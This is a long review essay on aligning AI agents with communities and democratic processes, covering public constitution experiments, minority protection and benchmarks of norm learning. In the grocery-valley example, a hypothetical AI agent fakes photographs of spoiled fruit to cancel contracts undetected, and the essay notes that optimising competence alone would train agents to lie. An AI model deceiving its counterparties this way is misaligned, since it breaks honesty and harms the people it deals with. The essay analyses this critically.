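Agents that each serve their own user well can produce a result that none of the users wanted. Edelman and colleagues give the example of trading programs that follow the letter of financial regulations but violate their spirit. The problem also arises in the market described earlier, where a supplier gains 10 by ignoring a court judgment and loses 0.25 for each of its 100 customers who leaves. Suppose each customer gains 1 by staying, because the supplier is cheap, and loses 3 from living where firms ignore the courts. One customer's departure almost never changes the supplier's decision, so every loyal agent keeps its customer with the supplier, and each customer ends up 2 worse off than if all of them had left.

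Negotiation between agents looks most promising here. A customer's agent could promise to leave a company that defies a court if at least 40 other customers do the same, which would be enough to make defiance unprofitable. People seldom make such promises because finding the others and checking on them takes too long, but agents could do both in seconds. The agents would still have to agree on what counts as defying a court, and people with no agent, or a weak one, would have little influence on the deal. Agents could also organise a boycott of a supplier for its politics in the same way.

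Reisman (2026), in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, now stresses that AI has to be good for communities as well as individuals and help people connect with one another. Communities, as well as individuals, would select and govern the agents that shape how their members think together. This differs from aligning AI to each person's preferences, since a community can want things that some of its members don't.

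### Reasons and roles

Edelman and colleagues' deepest objection to preferences is that they leave out people's reasons. A person may put career before family out of ambition or under pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, a model of their preferences records a difference in taste, even though the groups could argue about truth, dignity and safety, and one of them might change its mind. An account based only on preferences also can't explain why coming to reject slavery was progress. Edelman and colleagues want models of value that include reasons, but admit that such models are still mostly theoretical.

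Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the standards that suit their roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road whatever its passenger prefers. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which means admitting when it doesn't know what a person wants, leaving hard choices to that person and considering other people. The researchers think developers partly do this already, because they ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and rarely which one the raters want for themselves.

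This account leaves users much of their freedom, because an assistant's job is mostly to help people with their own plans. A defender of loyal agents could accept nearly all of it and call it loyalty within limits. The disagreement is about where the limits come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them for each role. The limits for car drivers are largely settled, but there is no agreement yet on whether a good purchasing agent checks a supplier's court record before placing an order.

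## Aligning AI to democratic processes

If a community has no agreed view on whether a purchasing agent should check a supplier's court record, it can vote on the question. Process alignment means making an AI follow what legitimate collective procedures decide, and protect those procedures. An agent follows a collective decision when it pays the legislated minimum wage even though its principal would rather pay less. It protects the procedure when it refuses to send a regulator 5,000 invented comments, even if no statute mentions AI-written comments.

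An agent could follow collective decisions without protecting the procedure that produces them. If a legislature voted, by the proper procedure, to close most polling stations in districts that supported the opposition, an agent that only followed collective decisions would help close them. An agent that also protected the procedure would have a reason to refuse, since the next election would no longer give everyone an equal chance to vote. AI companies' experiments have mostly collected rules from the public, which is easier to test than protecting the procedure.

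### The argument from legitimacy

The case for letting the public set AI's rules starts with the fact that developers' rules restrict people, yet no developer can prove its rules correct. In an example from Steingrüber and Baum, a personal assistant's constraints stop it from buying meat. The assistant gives its user no orders, but other people's values limit what the user can do with it. People may still accept a rule that nobody can prove right if they had a fair say in making it, much as the losers of an election accept laws they think unwise.

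This argument assumes that the rules coerce people, and Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is always true. Someone whose assistant won't buy meat can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, and is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. That changes if one assistant becomes the only practical way to shop. Keeping several differently aligned systems on the market might therefore prevent coercion without a vote.

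Competition between AI assistants helps users more than it helps the people their agents deal with. If customers' agents follow a rule against buying a supplier's goods, the supplier can't escape that rule by changing its own assistant. Ovadya and colleagues would leave most choices about AI to individual users, but see a stronger case for a democratic decision when a choice harms third parties who can't easily opt out, and the harm is large enough to justify the effort. An agent's treatment of court judgments seems to fit that description.

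Experts might also be able to justify rules without being certain which moral theory is right. They could score each rule under several theories, weight the scores by how likely each theory is to be right, and choose the rule with the highest total. Suppose they give one theory a 60% chance and another 40%. A strict rule scores 10 under the first theory and −20 under the second, and a lenient rule scores 8 and 5. The weighted totals are −2 for the strict rule and 6.8 for the lenient one, so the experts choose the lenient rule even though the strict one scores higher under the more likely theory. But people who disagree about right and wrong will presumably also disagree about how likely each theory is to be right.

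Another argument for voting is that large groups judge better than small ones. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. If each voter's chance is 45%, the majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. The calculation also applies only if there is a right answer, so people who favour voting on the grounds that nobody can be sure there is one cannot easily use this argument.

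Steingrüber and Baum raise two further problems. First, any democratic procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, and people who reject those values can reject the result. Second, if a procedure adopts only rules that everybody can accept, those rules may be too general to govern an agent's behaviour. For example, agreement that an AI should be respectful doesn't settle what it should do about a supplier's appeal. Adding more specific rules means imposing values again. The first problem affects all democratic procedures, but it is worse for a panel recruited online by an AI company than for a city council, because most residents already accept the rules under which the council makes decisions and the panel still has to earn that acceptance.

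### What AI companies have tried

In May 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Ten teams received $100,000 each. OpenAI followed up by forming a research team, Collective Alignment, to collect public input and "encode" it into its products, OODA Loop reported.

An Anthropic project went further, because it ended with a trained model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the statements to 275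 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

The researchers chose among these using a measure designed to protect minorities. Software grouped participants by how they voted and found two groups. A statement's score was the chance that a random member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same chance for the other group. If 90% of each group agree, the score is 0.81. If everyone in one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is only 0.6, even though 80% of all participants agree when the groups are the same size. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

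About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
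| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, from people's comparisons | 6 (±9) | 8 (±9) |
| Harmlessness, from people's comparisons | 0 (±9) | 22 (±9) |
| Social bias, nine kinds | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The reduction in bias is the clearest benefit. Raters found Anthropic's version slightly less harmful, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. The results therefore show that public input changed the model without greatly reducing its abilities, but not that the model did what the public asked.

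The model with the public's constitution scored two to three points lower on a test of how closely a model's answers match Americans' political opinions, and this held for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it more often declined to give an opinion, as a constitution that stresses impartiality would encourage. People can want an AI to behave differently than they do, and asking them for rules reveals this preference, while copying their opinions would miss it.

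Only one of the public's clauses is known to have reached a released model, and Anthropic's own staff wrote much of its 2026 constitution.

OpenAI has consulted people on its Model Spec several times. In February 2025 it was running a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about limits on speech, such as political content, sexual material and criticism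 of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant, and that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. Someone could approve of erotic content, for example, without having to consider children's safety.

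The participants had also written criteria for good answers, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published and tested. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ranking agreed about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore reflect the crowd's overall preferences better than those of individual participants. Hitzig and colleagues write that a shorter version, with at most four criteria per prompt, often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives".

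In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of consultation. It reorganised the Model Spec in October, and nothing obliges it to keep amendments that came from the public.

### How much the public decides

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale helps show which decision-making powers these exercises did and didn't hand over. The table applies the levels to an invented rule on whether agents should check suppliers' court records.

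| Level | What the democratic process does | The rule on court records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes it |
| 1 | Informs the company | A citizens' panel makes recommendations, and the company uses them as it sees fit |
| 2 | Specifies a finished decision | The panel's rule takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds the company | The company must adopt the panel's rule if it is feasible and within the panel's remit |
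| 4 | Starts automatically | A new panel with binding powers meets whenever, say, the company releases a model that can place orders |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

None of these four processes is both representative and binding on the company. Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, and OpenAI's consultations seem to belong there too. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

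A higher level on the scale isn't always better, because a binding decision by a badly informed panel could be worse than the company's own. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to hand over power, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. They prefer panels chosen by lot, like juries, whose members hear from experts and discuss the question. Polis voting involves much less discussion. A company can also use different levels for different decisions, such as keeping control of its release dates but accepting a binding rule on court judgments.

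### Whether wider participation is the right remedy

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. One of his objections is that such participation duplicates the work of existing legislatures and regulators. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their systems and can act faster than governments, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments aren't democratic. These are good reasons not to rely on government alone, but they don't justify agents preferring a company's panel to a legislature when the two conflict.

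Himmelreich also argues that participation uses up resources in ways that can cause injustice. Choosing panels by lot and paying their members would partly address this, because a random thousand people can represent millions. Anthropic's exercise asked each person for only about 38 votes. But voting on short statements uses few resources partly because nobody has to think for long, and a process that let people hear evidence and change their minds would use many more. He also worries that participants will be morally short-sighted. This can happen when, as in OpenAI's process, participants never have to weigh one principle against another.

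His remaining objections are that the call for democratisation answers no real demand for legitimacy, and that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. On the first, agents that can shut a supplier out of a market do seem to hold a power that needs justifying. His second objection is stronger, because a supplier that agents have wrongly boycotted needs a way to appeal and perhaps compensation, and a seat on next year's panel provides neither.

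Himmelreich proposes instead making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This still leaves ample room for process alignment, since agents could follow statutes, regulators and courts rather than consultations. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the broader project against eight sceptical arguments they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They concede that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, and much of the dispute with Himmelreich seems to come from that disagreement.

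### When the majority is wrong

Some critics accept that a process can be fair but still don't want AI to follow its results. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes minimum standards that no majority could lower. The AI's goal is competence, which it must pursue within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For instance, it couldn't exaggerate a medicine's benefits, even to persuade a patient to take it. Above these minimum standards, Kazeev and Phan would let AI adapt to local customs and to real differences in values, such as how to balance growth against conservation.

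They cite surveys to show how often popular values would fall below the floor. Some of these are weak evidence, because people can say that a practice is common or useful and still hate it. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. Stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

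Kazeev and Phan value democratic legitimacy but argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. A defender of process alignment can agree, because constitutions exist partly to stop majorities from doing certain things. The objection is stronger against aligning a model directly with majority survey answers than against a system with rights and courts.

Someone also has to write the floor. Kazeev and Phan admit that their choice of items comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each item can be judged by something other than its popularity. Facts can show whether a claim is accurate, and results can show whether advice worked. That argument works well for accuracy and less well for lawfulness, by which they mean rules that apply predictably and to everyone, not obedience to every statute. They would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected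 communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. That would be about level 1 on the Democracy Levels.

### Rules that go stale

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think collecting values from the public is worthwhile, but they object to treating democratic values as something developers can gather once and store in a model, because norms change and no list covers every case. They also object that developers choose who takes part.

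In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. An agent with an email account can report a crime, so whether it should is now a serious question about how agents enforce norms. The public's constitution doesn't cover this because the researchers had assumed the question would never arise.

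The obvious reply is to convene a new panel, which a level 4 process would do automatically whenever an agent gained an important new ability. That would keep the rules more up to date, but agents would still meet unforeseen cases between panels, so Hadfield and her co-authors propose Model Specification Institutions that agents could consult as cases arise. The objection is also weaker against an agent that follows courts and legislatures directly. If an appeal court overturns a supplier's conviction, an agent that checks the court's records can act on the new ruling the next day, without retraining.

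Edelman and colleagues take a position between collecting rules and following whatever norms people currently enforce. They would align AI and institutions at the same time, because an AI that faithfully serves a badly designed institution will reproduce its faults. For example, a platform reduces a person's wish for connection to "daily active users", and investors reduce it to quarterly revenue. Voting can distort what people want in a similar way. If politicians argue only about how to raise test scores, parents may never be able to vote for schools that produce creative people or good citizens, even if most of them want that. Governments also usually take years to revise their rules, while technology changes much faster.

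Edelman and colleagues also doubt that rules in ordinary language are enough. A short principle leaves its meaning open to a model's interpretation, and they cite AI moderators that ban members of minorities for using slurs those minorities have reclaimed. Their "thick models of value" would record a value's purpose as well as its name. Suppose a citizens' panel asks agents to treat suppliers fairly and explains that small firms can't afford lawyers. An agent could then apply that reason to a tactic the panel never mentioned, such as a large retailer disputing every invoice for a trivial sum.

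This would make collected values last longer without letting agents copy every change in public mood. But the agent would be interpreting the panel's reasons, so somebody would have to check its interpretations.

### A disliked minority

Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, and 2,000 of them belong to a religious community that owns several shops and a bakery. Its members have broken no law, but 70,000 residents dislike them and want the city's AI agents to refuse to buy from its businesses.

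Under the personal form of preference alignment, each agent does what its own user wants, so the community's businesses could lose about 70% of their customers. Under the aggregated form, agents act on everybody's combined wishes. If each of the 70,000 gains 1 from a boycott and residents outside both groups don't care, the sum favours a boycott unless each of the community's 2,000 members loses more than 35. With half as many members, each would have to lose more than 70, so the smallest groups get the least protection. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a fair count should leave out people's preferences about how others are treated, a moral limit that would remove the 70,000 from the sum.

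An agent aligned to democratic processes wouldn't act on the majority's dislike unless the council passed an ordinance. Even then, the agent would have to check whether a higher law, such as a constitutional guarantee of religious freedom, overrides the ordinance. If no court had ruled on the question, it would have to predict how one would rule. The agent's duty to protect the process gives it another reason to keep buying. People who lose their living because their neighbours dislike them may leave the city or stop speaking at council meetings, and can't take part in later decisions as equals. Alignment to democratic processes needs constitutional rights and courts that the majority doesn't control. Without them, an agent that only followed decisions would obey the ordinance.

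A consultation like Anthropic's would offer less protection than a constitution. Suppose 1,000 residents vote on whether agents should boycott the community. If the 30% who oppose a boycott form their own opinion group, the proposal scores close to zero and fails. If instead everyone outside the community supports it, the community's 20 members in the sample are too few to form a group, and the software puts them in one of 300. The proposal then scores 1 × 280/300, or 0.93, and easily passes the researchers' cut-off. The measure therefore fails to protect a small minority when it has no allies, which is when it most needs protection.

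Participants in OpenAI's study did protect people from discrimination. In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without being sued. On average, participants opposed helping even within the law, and wanted the AI to state a clear moral objection. The shorter list of criteria dropped the moral objection but kept the legal risks and the business case for hiring women. This is encouraging, but women make up about half of most representative panels, while a community of 2,000 people would have to rely on the goodwill of other participants.

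An agent that learned only from the city's living norms would probably be the first to join the boycott. If residents shun the community's shops and criticise anyone who shops there, the agent would conclude, without any vote, that buying from them is punishable. White Citizens' Councils in the American South enforced segregation in much the same way. Hadfield and her co-authors would reject this result, because they want agents to follow the institution that stands above local custom, which must respect everyone's equal worth. The community's protection then depends on that requirement of equal worth, which an agent can't learn by watching how this city behaves.

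| What agents follow | What they do if nothing limits the majority | The limit they need |
|---|---|---|
| Individual preferences | Boycott for each user who wants it, or for everyone if the sum favours it | Rights that no sum of preferences can outweigh |
| Democratic processes | Keep buying until a valid decision forbids it | Constitutional rights, independent courts and equal standing in later votes |
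| Living norms | Boycott once people punish those who don't | Equal worth for every member, ranked above local custom |

Kazeev and Phan's floor might not help either. They say it would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but an agent could carry out a boycott accurately, competently and honestly, and could call the boycott lawful if the ordinance applied to every buyer in the city. To prevent this, the floor would have to include equality explicitly.

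Democratic process has a practical advantage over the other two because it makes the majority act in public. An ordinance has a text and a date, voters can remove its supporters, and the targeted community can challenge it in court. If a boycott grows out of thousands of private instructions to agents, or out of what agents have learned from gossip, the community has nobody to sue. That advantage disappears if the courts are packed or the constitution allows the discrimination.

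The case is harder if the 2,000 are supporters of an unpopular party. Discrimination law often protects religion but not political opinion, so a court might uphold the ordinance. The agent's best reason to refuse is then to protect the democratic process, because people who lose their income for backing the losing side can't contest the next election on equal terms. Residents could still tell their own agents to avoid a shop because of its owner's politics, as people have always been free to do, but making that the default for every agent in the city would be far more dangerous.

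## Normative competence: learning a community's rules from its reactions

An agent that followed only its city's living norms would probably have joined the boycott of the disliked minority. Hadfield and her co-authors still want agents to be able to read these norms, because statutes and rulings leave a lot open and what people will tolerate keeps changing. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) gives the example of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agent that had learned in one month whether people expected masks in shops could easily have been wrong a few months later.

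Some developers have moved in this direction by asking models to use judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution contrasts rigid rules with adaptable judgement, which should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. But a model forms its judgement mostly in training. To follow changing norms, it also has to notice how people are reacting now.

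### The impartial spectator

Hadfield and her co-authors base their account of normative competence on the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. Smith thought that a moral person imagines a fair-minded, well-informed observer and asks how this observer would judge an act by the community's standards.

Judging whether an act deserves blame is different from predicting whether people will blame it. Suppose a customer overpays a shopkeeper by £20 and never notices. If the shopkeeper keeps the money, nobody will blame him, but he is still what Adam Smith called "the natural and proper object of blame". Someone who cared only about avoiding actual blame would keep the £20, and would also drop an innocent friend as soon as gossip turned against her.

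Smith argued that people learn what the spectator would think by living among others who approve of some things and disapprove of others. He was opposing philosophers who thought that people discover moral truths by reason, as they discover truths in mathematics. Hadfield and her co-authors use his idea against alignment methods that give a model a set of principles and ask it to reason from them.

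Some philosophers, including those at Seth Lazar's MINT Lab, instead use "normative competence" to mean good moral reasoning, such as noticing what matters in a situation, connecting reasons to it and reaching consistent verdicts. A model could do all of that well and still not know that market traders in a particular town consider haggling rude.

### Competence without compliance

Normative competence is the ability to detect when others are punishing something, work out which behaviour they are punishing, and adjust one's own behaviour. Normative compliance means keeping to the community's rules even when nobody would punish a breach. Hadfield and her co-authors regard a competent agent as effective and a compliant one as trustworthy.

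In a hypothetical example, a grocery chain's agent buys fruit from growers in a valley. The contracts let a buyer cancel at any time before delivery, but the growers consider it cheating to cancel after they have picked the fruit, unless it has spoiled. They charge buyers who do this higher prices the next season.

Suppose the trade is worth 100 a season to the chain. Once a season the market price falls, and cancelling after the picking would save the chain 30, but the growers would respond with higher prices that cost it 100. Human buyers who falsely claim that the fruit has spoiled get caught 60% of the time, so lying would cost the chain 60 on average, and they don't do it. An AI agent can fake convincing photographs of rotten fruit and gets caught only 10% of the time, so lying costs the chain 10 on average, which is less than the 30 it saves.

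| Agent | Average profit per season | Breaches per season |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the custom and keeps to it | 100 | 0 |
| Knows the custom and fakes spoilage | 120 | 1 |
| Doesn't know the custom and cancels openly | 30 | 1 |
| Avoids the valley in case it offends someone | 0 | 0 |

The agent that fakes spoilage is competent but not compliant. The agent that stays away never breaks a custom, but it is useless to the chain. The agent that cancels openly might be willing to respect the growers' custom, but it hasn't learned that the custom exists.

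### The formal model

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also defines both properties mathematically. The model has four parts:

- A classification scheme, *C*, labels each action in each situation. Here *C* is 1 if the community counts the action as punishable and 0 if it doesn't.
- A sanctioning scheme, *σ*, gives the probability of each response that members might make when they see a breach.
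- A pattern of behaviour for the whole community, *π*ₑ, puts the classifications into practice and is an equilibrium.
- The normative environment, *θ*, consists of *C*, *σ* and *π*ₑ together. The agent doesn't know *θ*, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and revises these as it sees how people behave.

For example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the valley does or doesn't punish late cancellation. It then sees another buyer cancel late without consequences. The growers would let one offender in five off if the custom existed and everyone off if it didn't, so the probability that it exists falls from 50% to about 17%. If the other buyer's prices rise instead, the custom becomes much more likely, although the growers may have raised them for another reason, such as an insult.

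The formulas below restate the essay's verbal definitions, so its own notation may differ. Let *V*(*π*, *θ*) be the total value that an agent behaving in way *π* can expect in environment *θ*, after subtracting the cost of sanctions. Let *π*ₖ be the behaviour of an agent that knows the environment from the start. An agent is competent to within *ε* if, on average over the environments it might enter,

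*V*(*π*ₖ, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*) ≤ *ε*

A small *ε* means that the agent loses little by not knowing the local rules at the outset. Sometimes *ε* can't be small. Leaving faked excuses aside, suppose half of all valleys have the custom and the agent can find out only by cancelling openly once. In a valley with the custom, it saves 30 and then loses 100, for a net loss of 70. On average it does 35 worse than an agent that already knew. If it never cancelled, it would lose even more within three seasons by missing the savings in valleys without the custom. Hadfield and her co-authors think agents can often do better than this because human communities have a lot in common and have so many rules for an agent to learn from.

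Compliance is a matter of low "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those in the community's normal pattern:

*SR*(*π*) = *N*(*π*) − *N*(*π*ₑ), where *N* = *C*₀ + *γC*₁ + *γ*²*C*₂ + …

Here *C*₀, *C*₁ and so on record whether each successive action was punishable, *N* is the expected total, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later actions less weight. With *γ* at 0.9 and one action a season, the agent that fakes spoilage has a regret of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Honest buyers have a regret of 0. The count includes breaches that nobody discovers, so it serves the same purpose as Smith's spectator.

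The two measures can conflict. In the valley, an agent that knows the custom and can fake photographs earns the most, 120, by lying. An honest agent earns 20 less every season. A developer who trained an agent to minimise *ε* would therefore be training it to lie. It would be safer to set a limit on sanction regret first and improve competence only within that limit.

### Why silly rules matter

Many rules that people enforce have no obvious point. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, such as a ban on theft, from "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. A rule that men must take off their hats indoors is silly in this sense, though people may enforce it as keenly as a ban on theft.

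"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" argues that silly rules, such as taking off one's hat, help a community see whether its enforcement still works. People who rely on their neighbours to punish thieves need to know whether the neighbours still would, but thefts may be too rare to show it. Suppose there is one theft a year, while somebody forgets to take off a hat every week. In a healthy community the neighbours scold 80% of offenders, whichever rule they break, and in a failing one only 10%. Someone who at first thinks the two equally likely, and then sees three offenders in a row get scolded, can be 99.8% sure that the community is healthy. That takes three weeks with the hat rule and three years without it. People also find out sooner if the neighbours have stopped scolding, and can start locking their doors.

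In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, silly rules made a normative system more robust and adaptable when people's confidence in it fell. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) notes that, in that model, the rules had to be not too burdensome to follow. It also tested the idea on simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them learn both to comply and to enforce.

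The explanation assumes that people who enforce the hat rule would also act against thieves, but a town can enforce its hat rule strictly while letting its richest family steal. Still, democracies have many customs like the hat rule. People stand when a judge enters the courtroom, and legislators address the chair instead of one another. Neither custom changes a verdict or a vote, but if people stopped following them, others might reasonably wonder whether they would obey the judge.

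Silly rules are also useful for testing whether an AI can learn a group's norms. As Hadfield points out, anybody could guess that a group has a rule about sharing food, since stable groups need one. A model might likewise know that rule from its training data without observing how people behave. If the rule is arbitrary, the model has to learn it from the group.

### A newcomer in a debating community

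Wynn, Satija and colleagues built such a test in *Reading the Room* (October 2026). Three AI agents answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Each writes an answer with its reasoning, reads the others' answers and revises its own over three rounds. Two of the agents belong to the community and always follow its rule. The third is a newcomer that nobody has told about the rule.

If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the members replied only "No response" and didn't explain what was wrong. The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and both members ran on GPT-5 nano. The newcomer answered more questions correctly when it could read the members' reasoning, so it stood to gain from learning the rule.

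All 48 rules were arbitrary. For example, a message had to include a lightning-bolt emoji, begin with the invented word "gramblix", stay under 30 words, or use "plok" instead of "therefore". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched the members talk to each other at first, then gradually took part more.

With only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to learn the rules, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, hardly helped. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that studies past discussions and rewrites the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four designs:

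| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to fit the patterns in past discussions |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to satisfy it |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they ignored, infers the rule and rewrites |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly it enforces it, then infers the rule and rewrites |

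The modules helped a lot, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time on average. Results also depended heavily on the model inside the module. Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 69% of the time, Qwen3 8B 36% and GPT-5 nano 35%. Modules added a required tick symbol 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice, as another rule required, only 6% of the time. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. An agent that understood the idea of a compulsory opening word should do about equally well on both.

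Next, the researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer did worst in this setting. In one case the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed stars, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module inferred that messages needed "velmish" instead. Modules that followed the real rule better tended to copy more of these habits, although those that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less.

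The newcomer may have copied the habits because doing so had no drawback. To test this, Wynn and colleagues limited its messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A sensible newcomer would skip the sonnet and keep the emoji. But accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the module models, both fell by more than half with every module.

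Young children also copy the pointless steps in an adult's demonstration, apparently because they think that is how the task is supposed to be done. But in experiments, preschoolers copied fewer of these steps when copying meant giving something up. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it the group enforces.

The modules' own instructions probably explain some of the copying. Direct Edit was prompted to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, so it was more or less supposed to copy habits. The Contrastive module had to avoid special characters when editing, although many of the rules required an emoji or a symbol. The Theory of Mind module had to ignore differences in length, although some rules were only about length. The results from the two modules that looked at sanctions are therefore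 better evidence of over-copying than of how well they can learn a rule.

The set-up has other limits. The averages for the modules come from fairly small models, well behind the best models of late 2026. The test involved one newcomer, a settled community and a single kind of task. The members never broke the rule, so the newcomer never saw anybody else being ignored. No children or adults took the same test, so the comparison with people relies on studies of quite different tasks.

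### Learning from other people's punishments

*NormGym*, a test published a month later by a group that again includes Hadfield, deals with some of these problems (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, and moves around a grid among several other agents to complete an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has a hidden rule, for example that people must queue in a zigzag or that only one group may use a certain door. An agent can break the rule, but a red X then appears on that agent for everyone to see.

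The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then repeats the errand in the same place and in a new one, without updating its belief about the rule any further. The researchers designed each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule, and counted a run as successful only if the newcomer finished the errand without ever breaking it.

They tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 50 rules. The best succeeded 55.3% of the time. That is respectable for a task a model can't solve from memory, but the sanctions were much clearer than a refusal to answer. The models sometimes corrected themselves after getting an X, but they learned little from the Xs that other agents got or from watching agents that followed the rule. Extra training did little to fix this.

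This is the more worrying weakness for an agent in a democracy. People learn most serious norms from what happens to others. Few managers have sacked an employee to please a politician, but many have read about someone who did and how people reacted. An agent that learns only from its own punishments would have to help an official punish an opponent once before it found out that the community objects. Like the agent in the valley, it would be punished for its first mistake, and the opponent would be harmed too.

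These tests are harder than ordinary life in one respect. Their rules are arbitrary, so an agent's general knowledge is no help. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that language models already have a great deal of common sense. A cleaning robot that runs on a language model doesn't need to be taught that a stray phone probably belongs to someone and a sweet wrapper doesn't. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to deal with a supplier that ignores a court has been trained on a lot of text about courts. Low scores should therefore worry us most where a community's norms are unusual or have recently changed.

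### Honesty and civic roles

General knowledge may also have gaps that ordinary alignment training doesn't fill. In April 2026, Ceresa compared how three older models represent honesty with how they represent "civic structure", the paper's term for a person's role, responsibilities, relationships and purposes as a member of a community.

The method measures a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The researchers gave each model 100 everyday situations, such as noticing that someone has left a phone on a bench, and asked it to respond to each one twice, once as, say, a "communal" person and once as an "independent" one. The difference in activity gives a direction inside the model that runs from independent to communal. They then presented 35 new situations with no such instruction and measured where the model's activity fell along that direction. A score near 1 means the model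 leans communal by default, and a score near 0 means it leans independent.

| Measure | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.707 | 0.905 |
| Role (communal or independent) | −0.047 | −0.039 |
| Purpose (collaborative or independent) | 0.146 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility (obligated or independent) | 0.219 | −0.176 |
| Relationship (accountable or independent) | 0.810 | 0.801 |

The paper concludes that civic structure did not improve between the two generations, but its results are more mixed. The score for purpose rose, the score for responsibility fell, and the score for role barely changed.

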